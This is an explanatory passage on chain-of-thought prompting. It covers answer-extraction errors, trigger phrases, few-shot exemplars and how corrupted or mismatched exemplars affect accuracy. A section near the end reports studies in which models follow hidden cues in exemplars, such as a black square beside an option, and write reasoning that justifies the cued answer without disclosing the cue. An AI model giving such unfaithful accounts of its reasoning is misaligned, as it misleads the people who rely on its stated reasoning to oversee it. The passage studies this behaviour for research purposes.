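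The model may also reach the right answer and then continue to a wrong one. In one problem, Melanie buys three video games for a total of $22.58 and already owns four others. The model reached $22.58, then subtracted the four games and answered $18.58. One unnecessary step accounted for 10% of the zero-shot errors but only 2.4% of the errors with exemplars, likely because exemplars, unlike the instruction alone, show the model where to stop. A reader without an answer key can catch some of these errors by checking whether the last step combines unlike things, such as dollars and games.

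On multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes names several options. Asked where a man watching nesting birds through binoculars might be, it answered "(A) or (D)", the sky or the countryside. The expected answer was C, a forest. This failure doesn't always lower the score. Asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, the model listed all five options, and the program took the first, A, which was right. In a sample of 50 correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 22% had faulty chains, often because the model named several options.

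### When answer extraction is at fault

An accuracy score depends on both the model's reasoning and the program's success in finding the answer. The second factor can matter a lot, as it did on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no. With the lead-in "The answer (Yes or No) is", direct answering scored 12.7%, while zero-shot CoT, with its matching lead-in, scored 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues removed "(Yes or No)" from both lead-ins, direct answering rose to 54.3% and zero-shot CoT fell slightly, to 52.3%.

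An apparent gain of 42 points thus became a loss of two. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the program often didn't find a "yes" or a "no". The same change on the coin-flip puzzles cut the gain from 79 points to 34.

Length limits can also cause errors by cutting the reasoning short. On a question about chocolate bars, the model was still setting up an equation when it reached the 128-token limit. When prompted for an answer in the second call, it gave $12 instead of $18. This is scored as a reasoning error, though a higher limit might have fixed it.

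Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, scored one set of solutions in two ways. They gave Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one exemplar for each GSM8K question. GSM8K marks its answers with four hash signs followed by a number. A program that looked for this format scored the solutions at 3.0%, because the model had rarely copied the hash signs. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the model was prompted to state its final answer as a number. Scoring software can also be biased against one method, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found for zero-shot CoT on GSM8K.

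The simplest protection is to count answers the program couldn't read separately from wrong ones. The program couldn't read 96.5% of Qwen2.5's answers, so a separate count would have revealed the problem at once. A score well below chance is another warning sign.

### Attempts at a better sentence

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the errors a model made with the usual trigger. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the model misunderstood 27, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in seven. They wrote a new trigger, mainly to prevent missing steps. It began "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, added instructions to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic.

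With text-davinci-003, the successor to the model of 2022, accuracy in percent was:

| Trigger | GSM8K | Average of six arithmetic sets |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| Plan-and-solve | 58.2 | 72.9 |
| PS+ | 59.3 | 76.7 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a gain of 1.8 points could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that PS+ helped less on GSM8K because the questions there use more complex language. That fits their error count, since a plan is little use if the model has misread the problem. Longer instructions weren't always better. Telling the model to extract the variables without telling it to make a plan did worse than "Let's think step by step".

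Other researchers had models search for the wording. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), a model proposes many instructions, and a program tests each on a few questions with known answers. The program then drops the low-scoring instructions and tests the rest on more questions. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added feedback. In each round, the model is given earlier instructions with their scores, listed from worst to best, and writes up to eight new ones.

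The second kind of search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With this instruction, PaLM 2-L, a base model from Google, scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. The words "Take a deep breath" can't have mattered much, because another search found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%.

These sentences don't transfer reliably between models, so a sentence found by search is better treated as specific to one model than as a general improvement to the method. The trigger from the earlier search, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", scored 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, 13 points below the plain phrase. Yang and colleagues note that the best format can depend on the model and the task.

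### Models that write steps unasked

A base model continues a question with whatever might follow it on a web page, such as a bare answer or another question. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and a good response to a maths problem usually shows the working. Developers have also deliberately added worked problems to the training data. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) attributes the unprompted steps of Meta's Llama 3.1 to training on chains of thought.

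The habit can cover some tasks and not others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave ChatGPT each question in three ways, with these accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith | Tracking swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 75.8 | 91.8 | 27.7 |
| Question and "Therefore, the answer … is" | 44.0 | 79.0 | 30.7 |
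| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 74.4 | 96.0 | 58.9 |

ChatGPT wrote out steps when given only an arithmetic question, but it tended to pick an option straight away when given only a puzzle about people swapping balls, so the instruction to reason step by step still doubled its score on the puzzle. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training included the arithmetic sets together with chains of thought, and point out that OpenAI had disclosed using the training questions from GSM8K and MATH for GPT-4. For ChatGPT this remains a conjecture. Ordinary worked solutions in the training data could have had the same effect, since people show their working more often in arithmetic than in such puzzles.

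A model may write out steps without being asked, so "no CoT" is an ambiguous label. On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 1.4 points lower with the trigger than with the question alone, but 30.4 points higher than with the prompt that asked for the answer at once. The first comparison measures the effect of the trigger, which matters when deciding whether to include it. The second roughly measures the effect of the steps, so it suits studies of whether written reasoning helps, but researchers have to make sure that the model does answer directly. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), for example, gave its "no CoT" models the instruction "Do not break the problem down, directly produce the answer."

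A baseline can mix step-by-step and direct answers within one test. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) gave ChatGPT expressions preceded only by the word "Calculate:". ChatGPT wrote steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly, scoring 74% overall. Explicitly asking for steps lowered the score to 66%. Recording the length of each output would reveal such a mixture.

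### What the instruction adds now

Pushkin and colleagues measured the effect of the phrase on three open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply and compared the result with the question alone, again on GSM8K:

| Model | Question alone (%) | With the phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral (trained for mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.1 |
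| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

Llama gained most, and one of its solutions suggests why. When asked how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, it answered "16 liters" before working through the problem. Its steps reached the correct figure, 15, but then continued and returned to 16. The researchers chose this problem to contrast Llama with Mathstral, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, a model can write steps unasked and put them after the answer, too late to help. Starting the reply with the trigger makes that less likely.

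Pushkin and colleagues expect that models will eventually do better with no instruction than with any phrase a person writes. In their own tests, however, the phrase helped all three models. On the harder quantum science problems in *QuantumBench* (2025), zero-shot CoT improved many of the ten non-reasoning models tested, generally by a limited amount and at a higher cost.

The extra gains from plan-and-solve and searched triggers have probably shrunk on models of 2025 and 2026, but this is less certain because these comparisons cover only the basic instruction. Plan-and-solve was meant to prevent missing steps, and a model trained on worked solutions should leave out fewer. The searched triggers owed much of their effect to a base model that scored only 34% without an instruction. Faghih and colleagues also found that rewording had a small overall effect, which suggests that there is less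 to gain from careful wording.

Recent work often combines the two model calls used in 2022 into one. The standard prompt in *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) is the question followed by "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". The \boxed{} part is a typesetting command that draws a box, so a program only has to read what is inside it. This prompt is a sensible default for an instruction-tuned model, provided that the token limit leaves room for the whole chain. If the wrong answers have missing steps, a planning instruction is worth trying. Anyone who tests many wordings should keep some questions back for a final check, because the best wording's score is usually partly due to luck.

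## Showing worked examples (one-shot and few-shot)

Worked examples show a model what the reasoning steps should look like and where to stop, which an instruction to think step by step does not. They also take some writing and make the prompt longer. In 2022, models scored higher on arithmetic tests with worked examples than with the instruction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit requests for reasoning later replaced worked examples, so most of the evidence on the examples comes from models of 2022 to 2024.

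### Building the prompt

The exemplar below adapts one that Wei and colleagues used:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Q: A server room has 9 computers. Workers install 5 more on each of 4 days. How many are there now? |
| Steps | A: The room starts with 9 computers. Five a day for 4 days makes 5 × 4 = 20 new ones. 9 + 20 = 29. |
| Answer phrase | The answer is 29. |
| New question | Q: (the problem to solve) A: |

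A few-shot prompt repeats the first three parts for each exemplar and ends with an empty "A:", which the model continues.

Exemplar questions should resemble those the model will answer, especially in the type of answer they call for. For AQuA, their only arithmetic test with multiple-choice answers, Wei and colleagues replaced their usual eight exemplars with four from AQuA's training set. Exemplars must also be excluded from the test. Two of their commonsense tests had no training set, so they used the first ten questions of each as exemplars and scored the model on the rest.

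Writing the steps takes no special training. The people who wrote chains for Wei and colleagues were told only to write down the reasoning that led to the answer. Showing one operation at a time is probably safer, because Kojima and colleagues found that few-shot CoT tended to fail when the model wrote an expression with three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

Every exemplar should end with the same answer phrase, because the scoring program uses it to find the answer. Kojima and colleagues used a program that looked for "The answer is" and read what came next. If the phrase was missing, the program searched backwards from the end of the output for anything in the right format, which could easily be a number from an intermediate step.

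The order of the exemplars matters most when there are only a few possible answers. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering exemplars without written steps moved GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a two-way sentiment test, from 54.3% to 93.4%. With written steps, order made little difference on arithmetic, where the standard deviation on GSM8K was 0.4 points over five random orders. On the coin-flip puzzles, where every answer is yes or no, the standard deviation reached 11.1 points for one writer's exemplars. This is probably because several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer, so it's best to mix the answers.

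A longer prompt also needs to distinguish the example from the problem the model has to solve. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) puts the new problem first, then a solved problem of similar type and difficulty between two lines that mark its start and end.

### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared exemplars that included steps with exemplars that gave only answers. On GSM8K, accuracy in percent was:

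| Model | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 family, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 family, 175 billion (text-davinci-002) | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Prompting with eight exemplars scored 56.9%, slightly above the previous best of 55%. The earlier result used a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of examples and a second model trained to check its solutions.

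Wei and colleagues report a threshold of about 100 billion parameters for these gains, but it is only a rough guide. PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA's rose by less than eight points at 137 billion. The threshold is also dated, since even without exemplars, the much smaller open models that Pushkin and colleagues tested outscored the largest PaLM.

To see how model size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a single missing step. The largest PaLM avoided many errors of both kinds. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Both models had the same exemplars, which evidently weren't enough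 to make up for the smaller model's weaknesses.

#### Different writers, different exemplars

To test whether the method depended on a particular set of exemplars, Wei and colleagues had two more co-authors write chains for the same questions, asked the first writer for a terser version, and drew three random sets of solved problems, written by crowd workers, from GSM8K's training data. They ran these tests on LaMDA because access to the stronger models was limited and expensive. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems that includes MultiArith.

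| Exemplars | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Writer A | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Writer B | 15.5 | 58.2 |
| Writer C | 17.6 | 60.1 |
| Writer A, terse version | 11.1 | 59.6 |
| Random sets from GSM8K | 12.6 to 12.7 | 53.9 to 60.9 |

Every set of exemplars with steps beat exemplars with answers alone, so the method doesn't depend on one person's style. But the choice of exemplars still mattered, because the best and worst of these sets differed by 6.5 points on GSM8K, nearly as much as the 7.8 points that Writer A's exemplars gained over answers alone.

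Accuracy varied more between writers on symbolic tasks. On the coin-flip puzzles, where guessing would give 50%, LaMDA scored 99.6% with Writer A's chains, 77.5% with Writer B's and 71.4% with Writer C's. In another trial, two co-authors could not write exemplars that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote exemplars that let the model do it perfectly. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that exemplars can't help with a task.

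### How many exemplars

Kojima and colleagues varied the number of exemplars for text-davinci-002, using the eight from Wei and colleagues. Accuracy in percent was:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 exemplars, answers only | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| 8 exemplars, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 exemplars with steps | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| 4 exemplars with steps | 89.2 or 90.5 | not tested |
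| 8 exemplars with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 exemplars, each solution opening with "Let's think step by step" | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Kojima and colleagues split the eight exemplars into halves and tested each, so there are two scores for four exemplars. These scores differ by eight questions out of 600, which could be chance. On MultiArith, the first two exemplars added about six points to zero-shot CoT, the next two about five, and the last four about three. On GSM8K, two exemplars were no better than zero-shot CoT, within the margin of error, while eight exemplars scored eight points higher than zero-shot CoT. When the exemplars had no reasoning steps, using eight instead of two made no difference.

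Adding exemplars doesn't always improve accuracy. *Resprompt* (2023) tested a variant of few-shot CoT on two versions of Meta's Llama, with 65 and 70 billion parameters, and found that more exemplars sometimes lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test. The paper suggests that the particular combination of exemplars matters. The older model also couldn't fit more than five of the paper's GSM8K exemplars within its limit of 2,048 tokens. In contrast, *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 improved on every dataset as exemplars with steps were added. When the exemplars gave only answers, going from one to several lowered its score on three datasets.

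Two to four exemplars are a reasonable start for a new task. After that, adding an exemplar that addresses a mistake the model keeps making makes more sense than adding another like the existing ones.

### A single exemplar

One exemplar is enough to show a layout, an approximate length and a style of reasoning. On a task that repeats a single routine, it can show the entire method. *Tab-CoT* (2023) prompted a model to write its chain as a table, with columns for the step, the subquestion, the process and the result. Adding one exemplar to this prompt raised accuracy from 85.0% to 100.0% on coin-flip puzzles and from 25.2% to 96.0% on joining the last letters of words.

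Wei and colleagues call such problems toy tasks, because the exemplar already contains the structure of the solution and the model only has to repeat it with new names. The gains in *Tab-CoT* are therefore weak evidence about performance on GSM8K, where each question needs its own plan.

A single exemplar doesn't always set even the format. Qwen2.5 rarely copied the four hash signs from the one exemplar Pushkin and colleagues gave it, presumably because it had learned during training to end solutions in its own way and one example didn't override that. Stating the required ending in an instruction as well adds very few tokens to the prompt.

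The main risk is that the model copies incidental features of the exemplar. If the only exemplar has two steps and an answer under 20, nothing in the prompt indicates that other problems may need five steps or have an answer in the thousands. In the biomedical tests, rewording the single exemplar notably changed performance, both with and without written steps. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that, on planning problems, models given exemplars with steps wrote answers in the same style but often didn't reach a correct solution.

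Models can also copy an exemplar's answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a few-shot prompt in which one exemplar paired the test question with a wrong answer. The model gave that wrong answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the exemplar, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. Repeating the exact question is an extreme case, but the result is a good reason to check the answer in any exemplar that closely resembles the questions being asked.

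Before relying on one exemplar, it's worth trying three or four separately on the same test questions. If the scores differ a lot, a prompt with two or more dissimilar exemplars is likely to be safer.

### What a model takes from exemplars

Several groups corrupted exemplars in different ways to test whether models learn how to solve a problem from them. If they do, wrong exemplars should seriously damage performance.

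#### Wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested direct answering, so their exemplars had no reasoning steps. They tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 exemplars per prompt. They replaced the correct answers in the exemplars with random ones from the same set of options, so a glowing review in a sentiment test might be labelled "negative".

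Accuracy fell by no more than five points in nearly all the models, and by about two on average. Replacing the exemplars' questions with unrelated sentences did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing the answers with random English words also lowered scores more, by 5 to 16 points, when the model predicted the answer from the question in the usual way. The models apparently used the exemplars mainly to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout.

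Correct answers in the exemplars can still help. When every answer was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly ten points on the classification tasks. The models could also largely do these tasks already. Random labels on film reviews can't teach a model what "negative" means, but these models didn't need to learn that from the prompt.

#### Exemplars from the wrong task

Kojima and colleagues took exemplars with steps from CommonsenseQA and used them on two sets of mathematics problems. AQUA-RAT is multiple choice, as CommonsenseQA is, while MultiArith asks for a number. Accuracy in percent was:

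| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no exemplars | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| CommonsenseQA exemplars | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Exemplars from the right kind of task | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The commonsense exemplars contained no mathematics, but they produced more than half the gain of the mathematical ones on AQUA-RAT and about an eighth of it on MultiArith. The likely reason for the gap is the different type of answer, though the two tests also differ in other ways. The single instruction did better than the mismatched exemplars on both tests, by more than 50 points on MultiArith. When no suitable exemplars are available, using the instruction alone is a better choice than borrowing exemplars from another task.

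#### Wrong reasoning

The most direct test of whether models learn reasoning from exemplars is to keep the answer and spoil the steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, did this by hand for every exemplar in the prompt. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. They have 39 left. Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions with these versions, among others:

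| Steps in the exemplars | What Leah's solution looks like | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 |
| Out of order | They eat 74 and have 32 left, and only then does the solution say what Leah started with | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant | Patricia is growing her hair, and all the numbers are different | 11.0 |

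The invalid solution makes no sense, and the 6 has no basis. Yet when the model reached a correct answer with these exemplars, its steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models had already learned to reason through these problems in training, and that exemplars mostly specify the form of the output.

They also report that invalid exemplars kept over 80% of the performance of valid ones (39.5% against 48.5%). That ratio overstates how well the invalid exemplars worked, because the model scored 15.4% without any steps. Invalid exemplars kept 73% of the gain over that baseline. On the 196 questions that only one of the two prompts got right, the valid prompt was right 134 times and the invalid one 62 times, so the nine-point loss was not due to chance and correct steps are still worth writing.

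Irrelevant steps did worse than no steps. In 15 of the 20 cases that Wang and colleagues read, the model followed the exemplars and wrote about something unrelated to the question, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The steps in each exemplar have to draw on that exemplar's question, or they encourage the model to ignore the question it is given.

In other tests, too, errors in the steps often did limited damage. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that illogical exemplars came close to logical ones and beat exemplars with answers alone. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, about equally well when the demonstration contained many errors. Wang and colleagues found that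 none of their changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on chains of thought for these kinds of problem.

In *Resprompt*, noise in the exemplars lowered a 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 2.3 points on GSM8K but by 14.2 points on AQUA-RAT. Errors may matter more on tasks the model handles less well, though two test sets are too few to establish that.

Training on demonstrations shows a similar pattern. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned a model on altered long chains of thought. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps hurt performance far more than changing the content within steps. In both prompting and training, how the steps follow from one another seems to matter more than whether each step is correct.

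### How closely exemplars must match the problem

If worked examples mainly bring out skills a model already has, they should help less when the model needs a procedure it doesn't reliably follow on its own. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which an agent moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks.

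They concentrated on an easy version, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. To solve it, the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The goals were stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, while the exemplars showed stacks of two or three. The prompts ranged from general advice to exemplars of exactly this version. Accuracy over 261 problems, in percent, was:

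| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Exemplar that checks each action against the rules, a method that suits any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Exemplars that take all stacks apart and rebuild them, a method that suits any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Exemplars that build one stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

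The general exemplar barely helped GPT-4 and lowered the scores of the other two models. It shows how to verify that a plan is legal but gives no method for finding one.

In tests by Stechly and colleagues, exemplars for Blocksworld in general gave GPT-4 most of the full improvement, and they worked better for Claude 3 Opus than the specific ones did. These results do not fully support their conclusion that only the most specific prompt comes close to the full improvement. An exemplar apparently needs to show a procedure that solves the problem, but the procedure can be somewhat broader than the problem requires.

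Length was a more serious limit. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the same procedure works for any number of blocks. A conventional planning program solved every problem.

Wei and colleagues reported a milder version of this in 2022 and presented it as a success. Their exemplars for joining the last letters of words used two-word names. With these, PaLM solved almost all new two-word problems, 94.8% of three-word problems and 63.0% of four-word problems. With exemplars that left out the steps, it failed almost completely on the longer names, so the steps did help it handle names longer than those in the exemplars. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on the same task with even more words, and accuracy fell to the level of direct answering. The model's answers to these long problems contained the right letters,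 but in the wrong order or number.

Coin flips were the exception. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on up to four flips, and its accuracy didn't drop below 90% until there were 31. That task only requires counting, which models already do fairly well.

Stechly and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from small errors that add up over a long chain. They built arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit, so only 118 different operations could occur. Five models got all 118 right when given each one separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that the model hadn't learned the procedure from the exemplars. The model may instead have miscopied the rest of the expression at each step, which testing the operations separately wouldn't detect.

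Users should include an exemplar about as long as the longest problem they will give the model. They should also test accuracy at several lengths, because an average over mostly short problems can hide a complete failure on long ones.

### Choosing exemplars systematically

Wei and colleagues did not tune their eight exemplars, and results differed depending on who wrote the exemplars, which suggests that choosing better ones could have improved the results. In 2022 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to choose exemplars, which differ mainly in how much human work they need.

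Auto-CoT, from *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), needs a pool of questions but no written solutions. A program groups similar questions into clusters and picks a typical one from each, and the model writes the steps when prompted with "Let's think step by step". On ten tests with GPT-3, these exemplars matched or beat handwritten ones. Some of the generated chains contain mistakes, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a few faulty exemplars may do little harm. Drawing from different clusters also makes the faulty exemplars less likely to all involve the same kind of problem.

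*Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) selects the solved problems with the most steps as exemplars. This improved accuracy by an average of 5.3 points on three mathematics tests and two other reasoning tasks. The improvement also fits the Blocksworld results, in which short exemplars didn't prepare models for long problems.

In *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built worked examples from the questions a model was least certain about. The model answered each question in a pool several times, and people wrote solutions for the questions on which its answers varied most. The method achieved the best results at the time on eight reasoning tasks.

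The last approach, from *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023), needs no pool of exemplars. The prompt instructs the model to recall or invent a few related problems and solve them before it solves the real one. This beat both zero-shot CoT and handwritten exemplars on GSM8K and MATH. The exemplars are tailored to each question, but the model has to write them every time, and a model that doesn't understand a problem may not produce useful related ones.

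All four results come from models that are several years old, so newer models may not show gains of the same size. Anyone who selects exemplars by their scores should also set aside some questions for a final check, as with trigger sentences.

### Patterns nobody meant to include

Models can pick up accidental patterns from exemplars as well as layout and answer types. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models few-shot prompts in which the correct option was always A. As Chua and colleagues recount, the models then tended to choose A on a new question and write reasoning that justified it without mentioning the pattern.

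This pattern doesn't affect every model. Its effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo was too weak for Chua and colleagues to use in their study, but other patterns affected the same model strongly. In one test, each exemplar had a black square next to the correct option, and the final question had one next to a wrong option. GPT-3.5 chose that wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the squares, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. The exemplars contained only answers, but the model wrote out steps for the final question. Chua and colleagues read 55 of the responses that had followed the square, and none mentioned it.

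Another of their tests involves a mistake that people are more likely to make than putting black squares in a prompt. Each question gives a bet's odds and outcome, and asks whether the bet was worth making. The correct answer depends only on the odds. In the exemplars, every good bet happened to win and every bad bet lost, so judging by the outcome also gave the right answers. When the final question broke this pattern, GPT-3.5 was wrong 47.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the exemplars had mixed outcomes.

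Reading the chain of thought often won't reveal that a misleading cue influenced the answer. In a sample of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions with various misleading cues, 27.2% gave the answer the cue suggested and supported it with coherent reasoning. In one response, the reasoning was that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth because it may mean businesses are investing in better technology.

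Reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but still in a minority of cases. Chua and Evans (2025) repeated the black-square test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and counted only cases where the square had changed the model's answer. Three reasoning models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, acknowledged the square in 17%, 25% and 35% of those cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 3%, the highest rate among the non-reasoning models.

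Before using a set of exemplars, it helps to list each one's answer, the position of the correct option, the number of steps and any detail that always appears with the same answer. Shuffling the options and rerunning the test will show whether the model's choices depend on the options' content or their position.

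## Prompting models that already reason by default

If exemplars mainly show a model what its steps should look like, they should be of little help to a model that already writes good steps, whether it is a recent instruction-tuned model or a reasoning model. Most tests on both kinds of model find little benefit from exemplars, and some find harm. A few tests find that exemplars help, and differences in experimental settings explain at least part of the disagreement.

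### Exemplars on instruction-tuned models

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3 and Gemma2 families, along with Ministral-8B, on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the study compares zero-shot CoT with the same instruction plus exemplars.

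#### The scoring error

Common evaluation software, including the OpenCompass package that Cheng and colleagues used, took the last number in a GSM8K solution as the model's answer. This fails when a model puts its answer in a box and then mentions another number. In one solution to a problem about walking speed, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software extracted 12.

The rule hurt zero-shot CoT most, because the few-shot exemplars ended with the answer and models tended to copy that ending. When Cheng and colleagues changed the rule to read the boxed number, zero-shot CoT went from scoring below the few-shot prompts to scoring above them. But they rescored only the zero-shot solutions, which biases that comparison toward zero-shot CoT. Their later comparisons apply the corrected rule to every prompt.

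They also masked parts of the exemplars with "xxx" to find out which parts the models were using, keeping the old scoring rule for this test. They masked the questions first, then the questions and the steps, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage. Exemplars with only the closing phrase left still helped, but when everything was masked, accuracy returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

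A closing phrase contains no reasoning, so its benefit must come from the format. The test can't show whether the steps also helped the models reason, because under the old rule, masking the steps could have lowered the score by damaging the reasoning or just by changing how the solutions ended.

#### Results under the corrected rule

When every solution was scored by its boxed answer, eight exemplars did about as well as zero-shot CoT or worse for most models. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing exemplars from the training data, including picking them at random, by similarity to the question, and by solution length, preferring long solutions as Fu and colleagues had recommended in 2022. Changing the number of exemplars made little difference. The largest gain was about 0.2% on GSM8K, or two or three questions. On MATH, nearly every set of exemplars did worse than zero-shot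 CoT.

Exemplars did substantially improve LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as the two 2023 models but did best without exemplars, so training seems to matter more than size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models' training data contained so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

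Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary exemplars were too easy for strong models by replacing them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These solutions usually worked better than the ordinary exemplars. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot CoT, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max for MATH. But the gains were limited, and the prompted models did not start checking their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

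#### Scrambled exemplars

Cheng and colleagues also corrupted the solutions in the exemplars by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". One shuffled solution begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read if they then". Accuracy hardly fell in most settings. With half the tokens replaced, Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better than with the intact solutions.

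In 2022, by contrast, irrelevant steps had lowered text-davinci-002's score below what it achieved with no steps. Newer models are probably better at ignoring bad exemplars, but the prompts also differed. Cheng and colleagues always included an instruction to reason step by step, so a model could follow that and ignore the exemplars. Their results show that exemplars add little to such an instruction, but not how models would perform without it.

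Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars. Their maps of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, show that Qwen2.5-7B gave the exemplars little weight while it generated a solution. But "ignore" is a little strong, because exemplars changed which GSM8K questions LLaMA3.1-8B got wrong. It made 183 errors without exemplars and 182 with eight of them, but only 91 of those errors were on the same questions. With the exemplars, it corrected 92 errors and made 91 new ones.

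The study tested only open models, with a single deterministic run per prompt, and only on mathematics, where recent models have had the most training. It tested no reasoning models and used DeepSeek-R1 only to supply exemplars.

### How a reasoning model learns to write long chains

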